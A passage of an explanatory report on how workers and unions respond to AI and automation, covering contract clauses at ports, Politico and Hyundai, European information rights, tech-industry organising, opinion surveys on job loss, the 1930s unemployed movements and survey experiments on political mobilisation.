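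The dockworkers can detect violations more easily than writers can. A few clerks have read-only access to the terminal's software and can see who has changed it and what other clerks have done. If they find a problem, the union can demand an outside audit. A terminal that has broken the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union can withhold labour if the operator refuses to admit the violation. Under the 1960 West Coast agreement, by contrast, a daily penalty reduced the workers' fund when they stopped work in breach of the agreement.

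West Coast dockworkers still have weaker protection against automation than those on the East Coast. According to the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers, the West Coast union can't interfere with labour-saving devices under its contract and accepts that robotic terminals will displace workers. Both unions can close major ports, so bargaining power alone doesn't explain the difference. The West Coast union accepted machines in return for money in 1960, and employers have kept the right to introduce them.

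### Journalists at Politico

The union at Politico and its sister publication E&E News represents just over 225 journalists, too few to disrupt a national industry. The Stand reports that the union's first contract, from 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI tools that would substantially affect work or could lead to layoffs. The company must also bargain in good faith and have people oversee the tools.

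Politico launched two tools without doing so. One published live summaries of events such as the 2024 Democratic convention, and the other generated policy reports for paying subscribers. The union filed grievances in August 2024. An arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that the company agreed to withdraw both products after further talks.

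A clause that requires only notice, bargaining and oversight led to the removal of two products. But the ruling took 15 months, and an employer that met all three requirements could still launch a tool the union disliked. The arbitrator also criticised the quality of these tools, writing that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That objection will weaken as the tools improve, though the duty to give notice and bargain will remain.

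### Hyundai and humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories, including one in Georgia, USA. In June 2026 Hyundai's South Korean workers voted 92% in favour of authorising a strike and demanded a veto over robots (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). The union hoped to use the threat of a strike to win job protections, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026).

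Hyundai's union went on strike for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years, and the company lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The article reports that the two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. Hyundai promised to share information on new projects. It also agreed to hire 500 technical workers over two years and to deal with new technology jointly with the union (권 and 황, *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 2026).

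The reported terms fall well short of a veto. The hiring is partly meant to fill gaps on the production line, so it may not increase the workforce, but it lets new people into the trade, unlike the New York typesetters' bargain of 1974. The union couldn't easily have stopped the robots altogether, because a veto in South Korea would not have applied in Georgia.

Hyundai and its union were considering fixed monthly pay for production workers (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*). Factory workers often rely on overtime and night-shift pay, which automation can reduce without eliminating anyone's job. A fixed salary would protect their income, though critics worry that it would weaken their incentive to work productively.

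### Legal rights to information in Europe

Workers in some European countries have by law what Politico's journalists had to bargain for. German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone in the workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. An employer has to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss the effects on jobs with it. The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense, and the employer needs its agreement to use technology that can monitor how employees behave or perform. If a larger employer plans major job cuts, the council can usually obtain compensation for the workers affected, but it can't forbid the cuts.

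Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell workers' representatives what rules and parameters lie behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions, hiring or dismissal. This helps with programs that rank applicants or assign shifts, but it doesn't let workers stop a program from taking over their tasks. In both countries, these rights do little for employees who have no elected representatives, as is common in small firms.

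American law gives workers much less. Employers with at least 100 employees must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, but no notice is required if they only stop hiring. They don't have to negotiate unless their workers have a union.

### Organising in the technology industry

Few American programmers belong to a union, so for most the first step would be to form one. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 people who had organised workers at 28 workplaces. They included engineers, customer-support staff, warehouse workers and union employees.

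Technology workers had formed unions before the latest fears about AI. Google subcontractors at HCL America won a union election in 2019, and staff at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter soon followed. Employees of Google's parent company formed the Alphabet Workers Union. People can join it without majority support, but it can't negotiate a collective agreement. More recently, video game workers launched a union open to people across their industry.

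Interviewees complained about AI less often than about low pay, discrimination, layoffs or the dismissal of a colleague who had spoken up. But one data analyst's job had turned into labelling data for systems that would automate the analyst's own work. A customer-support worker had already seen the company replace laid-off colleagues with workers in the Philippines, and feared it would use AI to justify job cuts.

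Layoffs both encouraged and discouraged organising. They gave people a reason to want a union, and at one company the union negotiated better severance pay. But after two rounds of layoffs elsewhere, workers feared that supporting the campaign would get them laid off next. Those on H-1B visas had more to fear, because their right to stay in the country depended on their employer. One interviewee also blamed the industry's belief in individual merit, which leads people to treat a layoff as a personal failure and work harder to prove their worth.

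Some technology workers have a financial interest in their employer's success. At one start-up, an investor withdrew funding after a union campaign became public. Many employees had money tied up in the company, and managers told them that a vote for the union could destroy the business. A worker with shares in an AI company might gain from a product that replaces people in their own occupation.

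The interviews also show exit weakening a campaign, as Hirschman's work would suggest. Some workers declined to take part because they were already looking for another job. At one company, management offered every employee money to leave, and most accepted, including the remaining organisers, which ended the union. Many later struggled to find work that paid as well, which they had expected to be easier, and they no longer had a union through which they might have pressed for change.

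Distance made it harder to build trust. One organiser said people are less willing to strike alongside colleagues they don't see every day. American labour law also excludes staff abroad from the group of workers who vote and bargain. At another company, management used this exclusion to portray the union as hostile to foreign colleagues, and the campaign failed. Even a successful union can disappear if a buyer acquires the company's assets instead of its shares, treats the staff as new hires and declines to recognise their union.

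Sum and colleagues interviewed only people who had organised, so they can't say how many others stayed out because of fear, indifference or free riding. Organisers may also be more willing to blame managers than to admit that colleagues weren't interested. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles organisers meet, but they can't establish which obstacles matter most.

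Remote or scattered work evidently does not always prevent organising. Starbucks baristas have relied on chat groups and video calls to organise hundreds of small shops that are far apart. Reiber, Chator and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 workers in several industries for *Organizing in the Digital Age* and found that such tools were essential to recent union successes but brought problems with security, trust and too many messages.

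The Starbucks campaign also fits the theories of Olson and Granovetter. The first shop, in Buffalo, voted 19 to 8 for a union in December 2021. Only 27 people voted, so each could see that their choice mattered, and baristas elsewhere learned from the publicity that others had already taken the risk. Organisers at a technology company with thousands of staff start without either advantage.

### How employers resist union campaigns

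Nearly half of American workers say they would vote for a union, according to research cited in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026), but only a tenth belong to one. The paper attributes much of this gap to employers' resistance. Reiber, Kim and colleagues collected 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University and looked for ways the employers had used digital technology against the campaigns.

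Employers used four tactics in all three campaigns. Surveillance was the most common, with 33 recorded instances. The others were separating workers from one another, intimidating them, and getting strikers' work done without them. AI can help with the last of these. When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike in 2024, a dean suggested that lecturers could use generative AI to give feedback on assignments.

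Reiber, Kim and colleagues chose cases in which technology was already known to have played a part, and they did not look for employers' accounts. One of the researchers had helped organise at Boston University. Their study shows that employers can use these tactics, but it can't show how often they do or how many campaigns fail as a result.

Retaliation makes the free-riding problem worse. In the earlier example, joining a campaign cost a worker $200 and raised their expected gain by only $0.50. If joining also carried a 2% risk of losing $50,000 in earnings to retaliation, it would cost another $1,000 on average. Members-only legal help worth $250 would then no longer persuade a self-interested worker to join.

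American law offers limited protection to workers who organise. Employers can't legally dismiss people for organising, but a dismissed worker has to prove that this was the reason. A worker who succeeds can usually get their job back with lost pay, but the employer isn't fined. One organiser interviewed by Sum and colleagues thought the amount their company had paid was trivial compared with its income.

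It is hard to tell whether exposure to AI makes people more likely to unionise. Workers are filing for union elections at almost twice the rate of four years earlier, according to Reiber, Kim and colleagues, but baristas, warehouse workers and graduate students have led some of the best-known campaigns, and AI was not their main complaint. Membership figures by occupation don't answer the question either, because unions were already weak in computing and finance before employers adopted AI. A better test would compare union elections before and after AI spread, in exposed and less exposed occupations that started with similar levels of membership.

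### Can other workers win similar terms?

In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that unions have already won contract safeguards against AI and that Congress should make organising easier. It reasons that workers know best how a technology affects their jobs, and need a union to act on that knowledge. Its partners on the brief include a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO union federation, so it has an interest in presenting these contracts as a model.

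The Politico dispute supports this argument, because a small union enforced its contract against a company that had ignored it. An employer also gives up little by agreeing to give notice and bargain, especially if it has no immediate plans to replace anyone. Many unions could probably win such a clause.

Bans are much harder to win. The dockworkers could close ports on two coasts, and few other workers can do so much damage so quickly. Employers may be able to send the work of programmers, translators and call-centre staff abroad, or give more of it to the software those workers object to. Even workers who can cause large losses don't always get what they demand. Hyundai's workers demanded a veto and settled for much less.

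Most US workers whose jobs are exposed to AI have no union, which is a more immediate obstacle for them than the wording of a contract clause. The PRO Act, a bill that the Economic Policy Institute supports, would fine employers for retaliation and let unions collect fees from everyone they represent, including in right-to-work states. The fines would make organising less risky for workers, and the fees would reduce free riding once a union exists.

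Better labour law would still do little for people employers never hire, and the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people. Clauses on notice, consent and severance mainly protect people who already have work. Minimum staffing rules and Hyundai's promise to recruit 500 people can keep some entry-level jobs open, but such terms are unusual.

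## Surveys and field studies of people who fear or lose work

Pollsters can reach workers with or without a union. They ask separately whether AI will eliminate jobs in general, whether it will eliminate the respondent's own job, and whether it is among the country's most important problems.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. The share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years had risen seven points since 2024, and among adults under 30 it had risen from 61% to 73%. Only 5% of all adults expected more jobs. Pew also polled 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that pessimists about jobs outnumber optimists. Americans were the third most pessimistic,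 according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

Far fewer workers expect to lose their own job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's latest figure for workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete. A separate Gallup panel asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to new technology within five years.

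| What Americans said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | Adults, 2026 | 79% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Adults, June 2026 | 71% |
| Technology could make my job obsolete, and this worries me | Workers, 2026 | 27% |
| My job is very likely to go within five years | Workers, most surveys from 2023 to early 2026 | 3–4% |

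These answers can all be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, and nine workers in ten would still be right to think their own job was safe.

Worry about unemployment in general and worry about losing one's own job seem to be largely separate. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in early 2019, all of whom had a job or wanted one. More than half in each country expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and about a tenth expected them to lower it. Just over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that automation would make them unemployed within five years.

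The correlation between the two answers was below 0.1, so expecting higher unemployment was almost unrelated to fearing for one's own job. The unemployment question had no time limit, while the question about people's own jobs did. This difference may explain part of the gap between a half and a quarter, but it is a less convincing explanation for the weak correlation.

Arntz and colleagues found that personal worry depended mostly on the job. It was higher among people who had been unemployed and, especially in the United States, among those with routine tasks or changing job requirements. Worry about unemployment in general had more to do with politics, at least among Americans, and was stronger on the left than on the right.

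Whether people fear for their own jobs or for other people's matters for mobilisation, the step from holding a view to acting on it with others. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs to AI may support a law to protect them, but has little to gain personally from paying union dues or going on strike. People who fear for their own jobs have a stronger reason to act, and their workmates often do similar work and may share the fear, which should make them easier to organise. But there are fewer of these people, and those with a history of unemployment may feel least able to risk a job.

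In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults who expect fewer jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, while the share of workers worried about their own job rose from 20% to 27%. The gap between the two hardly narrowed, from 53 points to 52, but personal worry grew by about a third. That worry had ranged between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021, then reached 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*.

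Many people expect the harm to come later. In August 2025 YouGov polled nine Western countries and found that 16–27% of people in work worried about AI's effect on their current job. When it asked about their future career, the figure rose to 33–36% in the four English-speaking countries, and to 40–49% among people aged 18 to 29 in those countries.

Few people have lost jobs to AI so far. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans that put job losses from AI at about 3% of workers. The poll also found that 6% had moved into a role created by AI and 9% had won a promotion linked to it. It reached only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost work to AI and was still unemployed. Even so, workers in 2026 may well have seen more colleagues benefit from AI than lose work to it.

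Workers who worry about AI often respond alone. Gallup found in its panel that workers who were more anxious about losing their job to AI were more likely to intend to look for another one, as the exit explanation predicts. Others avoid the technology. Sanders (2026) reports that many workers who don't use AI prefer to work without it or object to it on ethical grounds.

### How AI ranks among other issues

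Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From April to October 2026, no more than 1% named computers or technology, and in October only 1% named unemployment (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). At the midterm elections in November, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Shortly before the elections, voters told Gallup their top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

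Yet in Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters thought it at least important for anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan to regulate AI and protect jobs. The difference from Gallup's result comes largely from how the questions were asked. Respondents can call any number of issues important, and few people would object to a clear plan. With Gallup's open question, they have to choose between issues, which is closer to what they do when they vote or decide how to spend a free evening.

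Open-ended survey questions probably understate worry about AI, because someone who fears losing work to it may answer "the economy". Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, report a sharp rise in the share of adults very concerned that people who want work can't find it. They suggest that fear of AI may be contributing to the rise, even if AI is not yet taking many jobs. But a politician who reads such polls will see demand for a better economy and can promise that without mentioning AI.

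### What people value about work

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) examines what people think they would lose along with a job. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the research. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs sorted 6,224 of them by what they valued most about work. A third chose purpose, learning or contributing to society, 26% chose pay and benefits, 23% the company of others, and 17% status.

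In Jacobs's model, fully compensating someone for leaving a job requires their salary plus the value they place on anything else the job gives them that they couldn't get elsewhere. Someone who earns $50,000 and values the purpose and companionship of work at another $10,000 would still be $10,000 worse off with a benefit that replaced only their salary. This could explain why generous welfare payments don't always prevent political anger among people who lose work to machines.

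Jacobs asked workers how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs voluntarily. About three quarters would leave for their current salary or less, but a fifth would not leave even for 120% of it. This suggests that most workers would accept a good enough buyout, as New York's typesetters did in 1974, although few employers have offered a full salary for life.

On average, workers who cared most about pay had the gloomiest view of AI's effect on politics. In Britain, where the survey included extra questions, they were also the most in favour of redistribution and of dismantling existing institutions. But expecting AI to harm jobs in one's industry was more strongly linked to political views among workers who valued purpose, company or status. In these groups, those who expected such harm were much more pessimistic about politics, and more inclined to think the system was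 rigged, than those who did not.

One reading is that people who love their work stay calm about AI until it threatens that work, then react strongly. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already think the system is rigged may expect employers to use AI against them. A third factor could also produce both answers, as when someone in a declining industry distrusts politicians and expects the worst from any new technology. Jacobs controls for income, occupation, education and other characteristics, but can't control for everything, and says the results are not causal. Interviewing the same workers before and after their employer introduced AI would be a better test.

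The groups also overlap, because about 2,000 respondents gave their top rating to two or three kinds of motive. Jacobs used a tie-breaking rule to place them, though the results were similar without it. Most of the Indian sample were graduates in white-collar jobs. The survey measured opinions and voting intentions, so it can't show whether anyone joined a union or a protest.

About 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. In the United States, much of the worry is therefore in offices where hardly anyone belongs to a union.

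### Marienthal after the factory closed

The best-known study of a community without work, *Marienthal* (1933) by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, found that people mostly did not act after losing their jobs. Marienthal was an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile factory had closed by early 1930. By the winter of 1931, about three quarters of the village's 478 families depended on unemployment relief.

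The research team collected household budgets, diaries and club records, and timed how fast people walked down the main street. Marienthal used to have a busy political and social life. Between 1929 and 1931, loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although people had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging. The Social Democratic Party lost about a third of its local members, and most clubs shrank too. The exceptions were a few clubs that offered members some financial benefit, as Olson's theory of selective incentives would predict.

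The researchers visited 100 families and judged 48 resigned, 25 apathetic, 11 in despair and only 16 "unbroken". The unbroken families had an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult, after adjusting for children, compared with 19 for the apathetic ones. Poverty probably wore people down, although more resilient families may also have been better at finding money. The study had no similar village with a working factory for comparison, and Austria was in a deep depression. But it is strong evidence against the idea that people become steadily more rebellious as their situation gets worse.

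### From hardship to political action

In *Injury to Insult* (1979), the political scientists Kay Lehman Schlozman and Sidney Verba asked why unemployed Americans had so little political influence. They relied mainly on a 1976 survey of employed and unemployed people in American cities. They treated political action as the last of several steps. Roughly, people have to experience unemployment as a hardship, see it as a problem they share with others, want the government to address it, and then act.

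The unemployed were short of money and much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, and they wanted the government to help the unemployed. But they were hardly more likely to see themselves as part of a class with common interests, and most still believed that hard work would be rewarded. They were less politically active than people with jobs, mainly because they tended to be younger and less educated. Unemployment itself had little effect on how active they were.

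Research is divided on whether economic hardship raises or lowers voter turnout. Steven Rosenstone, in *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982), found that unemployed and poor Americans were less likely to vote, and argued that they were preoccupied with getting by. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky, in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014), found that turnout rose with local unemployment. Both findings can be true, because most voters in a place with high unemployment still have jobs. They may vote because they are worried, while their unemployed neighbours stay at home.

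Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff used German data that followed the same people over time. In *Off to a Bad Start* (2017), they found that unemployment in early adulthood reduced people's interest in politics for years afterwards, while later unemployment had little such effect. This is discouraging for any movement against AI, because AI's effects on jobs so far seem to fall mainly on the young.

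Yotam Margalit's *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013) followed Americans through the financial crisis. People who lost their job became more supportive of welfare spending, and the change was largest among Republicans. Much of the added support faded once they found work again, so a movement of the unemployed keeps losing supporters, often including its most capable members.

With AI, most people probably drop out at the start of the chain, because they have not lost work and don't expect to. This supports the explanation that the harm is late or uncertain, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even people who have lost a job rarely act. They tend to drop out later, between wanting help and joining with others to demand it. Blaming the wrong cause makes them even less likely to join. For example, a translator who was dismissed because of AI but blames their own performance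 doesn't know which other people have the same problem.

### The unemployed movements of the 1930s

During the same depression that left Marienthal's residents resigned, unemployed people in the United States and Britain joined large movements. American Communists began setting up Unemployed Councils in 1930, and Socialists and followers of the labour activist A. J. Muste organised rival groups. The organisers recruited in breadlines, at relief offices and in blocks of flats, where unemployed people already met.

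Much of what they did helped particular families immediately. When a landlord evicted someone, neighbours carried the furniture back inside. When a relief office turned down a claim, a crowd might refuse to leave until officials paid. In Chicago, police killed three people at an eviction protest in August 1931, and the mayor suspended evictions for a time. When the city cut relief by half the following year, tens of thousands of people marched, and officials reversed the cut.

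In Britain, the Communist-led National Unemployed Workers' Movement organised hunger marches to London and represented people who appealed against benefit decisions. Its greatest success came in early 1935, after new national rules reduced many people's benefits. Around 300,000 people protested in South Wales on a single Sunday, and within days the government let claimants keep the old rate if it was higher. In the more famous Jarrow march of 1936, about 200 men walked nearly 300 miles to ask for work for a town that had lost its shipyard. The organisers kept the march separate from the Communists, and it won almost nothing at the time.

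The difference in results fits the evidence from union bargaining. Officials could restore a benefit quickly, and crowds outside relief offices gave them a reason to do so. Creating jobs in Jarrow would have taken years, and the marchers could not disrupt anything the government needed.

These movements also gave people a personal reason to take part, such as keeping their home or winning an appeal, which reduced free riding. Existing parties supplied experienced organisers. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in early 1933, which made it harder for people to blame themselves for losing a job.

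Even so, most unemployed people never joined. By one estimate, the Workers Alliance, which brought together the main American groups in 1936, had about 300,000 members at the end of that year, roughly 3% of the about nine million people out of work. The British movement probably never had more than about 50,000 members at once, at a time when nearly three million people were unemployed. Small minorities won these concessions, although governments facing such high unemployment might have spent more on relief anyway.

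Both movements declined partly because conditions improved. In the United States, federal work programmes employed millions, including many organisers. The Workers Alliance turned increasingly to lobbying, which Piven and Cloward blame for its weakness. It also split over Communist influence. Rearmament and war then created jobs in both countries.

People who lose work to AI today have fewer chances to meet. Most Americans claim unemployment benefits online or by phone, so there is no queue where organisers could recruit. A graduate who has never held a job usually can't claim at all. Unemployment insurance, which most American states lacked until the late 1930s, also makes the first months without work less desperate, so people have less reason to organise, even though they have more time to do it.

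### Whether stated concern predicts behaviour

Polls on AI record what people say, and few pollsters follow up to see what respondents do. Arntz and colleagues cite several studies in which survey answers correlated with behaviour. Their own survey also included one real decision, in which respondents chose how much of a $1,000 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. But a correlation doesn't show how many people will act. Workers who say they would strike may be ten times as likely to strike as those who say they wouldn't, even if most of those who say they would never do it.

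A Dutch study shows how few supporters of a protest may take part in it. For *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed just over a hundred residents of a town near Amsterdam before and after a large peace demonstration in The Hague in 1983. About 74% supported the demonstration's aims and the campaign had reached 59%, but only 10% intended to go and 4% went. The largest drop came between hearing about it and deciding to attend, and more than half of those who planned to go stayed at home. The sample was very small, and a peace march differs from a strike, in which workers lose pay and may lose their jobs.

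Even when average worry is low, enough people may be worried to start a movement. If 27% of American employees worry about technology making their job obsolete, that is about 40 million people, and a movement of a million would need only one in forty of them. Polls can't be used to predict which of them would join, because that depends on whether someone asks them, who else is joining and what they stand to lose.

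## Survey experiments on what moves people to act

Workers who fear automation tend to be younger and less educated than those who don't, so polls can't show whether the fear itself makes people want to act. Researchers can test this in survey experiments by giving some respondents news or arguments about automation.

### Bad news about a worker's own job

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one. The survey ran in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Each respondent first estimated their chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35%.

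Golin and Rauh then showed a random half of respondents a figure for their occupation and how it differed from their estimate. The figures were averages from a 2020 survey of workers. Some respondents read that their figure came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it reflected the opinions of people in similar jobs, but the stated source made little difference to the results.

About 55% of those who saw a figure got bad news, meaning the figure was higher than their own estimate. When the gap was under 50 percentage points, these workers rated themselves 2.8 points more likely to join or stay in a union than similar workers who saw no figure. When the gap was 50 points or more, the difference was 9.3 points, and workers also wanted a much larger universal basic income and an average income tax rate 4 points higher. Good news had no effect on interest in unions.

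Bad news did not make workers more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Yet among people who saw no figure, those who feared automation more were also keener to do both. Something else, such as an insecure job, may explain both answers, so a pollster could easily have concluded wrongly that fear makes people retrain. The lack of an effect from bad news also counts against the idea that threatened workers mainly look for a way out of their occupation, at least when the only threat is a figure shown in a survey.

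The effect on voting is less certain. People who got worse news were more likely to say they would not vote in the next presidential election. But when Golin and Rauh divided respondents by how good or bad their news was, none of the groups differed clearly from people who saw no figure.

The union result has weaknesses too. Workers could get very bad news only if they had put their own risk at 50% or less and their occupation's figure was far higher. In the most extreme case, a worker who had answered zero saw a figure of 100%. An average that high probably came from a handful of people, and workers may not have believed it. Participants also didn't have to join a union, which most American employees could not do without first organising one.

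Golin and Rauh's paper has circulated for years without appearing in a journal, and in July 2026 the economics database IDEAS listed only working-paper versions. A larger survey in 2024 measured willingness to sign a petition instead of interest in unions, so it can't confirm their main result about collective action.

### Political speeches and a real petition

Politicians and campaigners usually talk about everyone's jobs rather than any one person's. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such talk. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned 3,304 of them to read nothing and the rest to read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician.

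In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before they could continue.

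Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. They could also choose to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change small enough to be due to chance.

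| Answer | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign one of the petitions | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8* |
| Would sign the petition to protect workers | −2.3 | −1.4* | +0.9* |
| Would sign the petition to promote AI | −1.3* | −3.4 | −0.9* |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true of the optimistic and balanced speeches but not of the pessimistic one. The pessimistic speech may have had a small effect in either direction, because its margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.7 points in willingness to sign to a rise of about 3.3.

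The fall in signatures after the optimistic speech matters more to a campaign to protect jobs, because that speech seems to have reassured some people who would otherwise have signed the petition to protect workers. The balanced speech mainly discouraged people from signing the petition to promote AI.

The pessimistic speech persuaded people that politicians should act, but did not clearly make them more willing to sign anything. This may be because the politician had promised to protect workers, so readers could leave the matter to someone else, much as Olson's free riders do. Battiston and colleagues did not test a speech that asked readers for help. Another possible reason is that many people were already worried. Before reading anything, about two thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

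The pessimistic speech seemed to move some people who had little reason to fear for their own jobs. It raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among those not in employment, education or training, many of whom were probably retired. These people may have been thinking of their children or of workers in general. But Battiston and colleagues examined many subgroups, so a few such differences could arise by chance. People in occupations more exposed to AI did not become clearly more willing to sign overall, although slightly more of them chose the petition to protect workers.

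The results also varied by country. In the United States, the optimistic and balanced speeches each cut willingness to sign by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy, willingness fell by 1 to 3 points, which could have been due to chance. The differences between the countries could also be due to chance.

At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link and sign. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would, but only 320 people, or about 3%, did so, roughly one in fifteen of those who had agreed. In the Dutch study of a peace march, about four in ten of the people who intended to go went, even though marching takes far more effort. Survey respondents may have agreed on impulse, whereas the Dutch marchers had made plans. The polling company also insisted on placing the link on the last screen, when some people may have lost interest.

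The balanced petition, the mildest of the three, did best once people had to sign publicly. Among respondents who had read no speech and were willing to sign a petition, about as many chose the balanced one as the one to protect workers. But the balanced petition received 52% of actual signatures, compared with 36% for the one to protect workers and 12% for the one to promote AI. In a later survey, people associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear. Some people who favour stronger measures in private may hesitate to support them publicly.

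Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to speeches, so they can't tell whether any speech changed how many people signed. Their claim about mobilisation therefore rests on what people said they would do. Even if the signatures could have been matched, there were only about 80 per group, too few to distinguish an increase of less than roughly 30% from chance.

They calculate that the same rate of signing across the population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That is far too optimistic as a forecast, because an ordinary petition doesn't reach every adult at the end of a paid survey. But a campaign can ask people more than once and have their friends ask them.

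The speeches had no lasting effect on policy views. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found that their views no longer differed, whichever speech they had read, or if they had read none. By then many had heard a lot of other political news, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government.

The speeches also didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. This may be why Battiston and colleagues didn't find a greater willingness to act collectively, while Golin and Rauh, who told workers about their own jobs, did. The comparison is loose, though, because workers can bargain with an employer through a union but not through a petition.

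### Blaming machines, foreigners or nobody

People may be slower to act against automation because they find it harder to blame than foreign competition. Chaudoin and Mangini's car-plant experiment, which compared jobs lost to American machines with jobs moved abroad, included two other versions of the story. When the machines came from a foreign firm, respondents put more weight on restrictions than when the machines were American. When the jobs moved to another American state, respondents put more weight on help for the unemployed than when the jobs moved abroad.

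People thus responded to whether the cause was foreign as well as to whether it was a machine. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that Americans will want more limits on automation, including American automation, if more of the technology comes from countries such as China.

Politicians may also gain less by opposing automation than by opposing other perceived threats to jobs. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) examined whether candidates can win support by promising to protect workers from new technology. According to Battiston and colleagues, the results show that such promises are less effective than promises to protect workers from offshoring or immigration. A separate American experiment led by the political scientist Leonardo Baccini had a similar result. Offshoring layoffs made people more inclined to favour authoritarian leaders than automation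 layoffs did, according to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026).

People may not act because they don't think the government can do much about automation. In a survey experiment reported in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that people saw government as able to address job losses from trade, but had less confidence that it could address those from automation. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to vote or petition over AI, however worried they are. This belief would also explain why a pessimistic speech can convince people that politicians should act without leading them to act themselves.

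All these experiments gave respondents a cause for the job losses, but outside a survey, people may not know the cause or may get it wrong. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether correcting them would change their politics. Zhang gave people evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs, but their opposition to trade and immigration did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Either jobs were not the reason for their opposition, or a short correction was too weak to change a settled view.

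A survey experiment by the economist Colombe Ladreit suggests that mistaken beliefs do partly explain why opposition to trade and immigration grew after firms adopted robots. The two results are compatible if people form a view because of a mistake but keep it after someone corrects them.

In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people who expected AI to replace workers favoured taxing and regulating it, but also restricting immigration. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that they expect more competition for fewer jobs. Workers who oppose immigration may therefore still correctly see AI as the threat, even if they support a candidate who talks only about the border.

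### Watching AI work and using it

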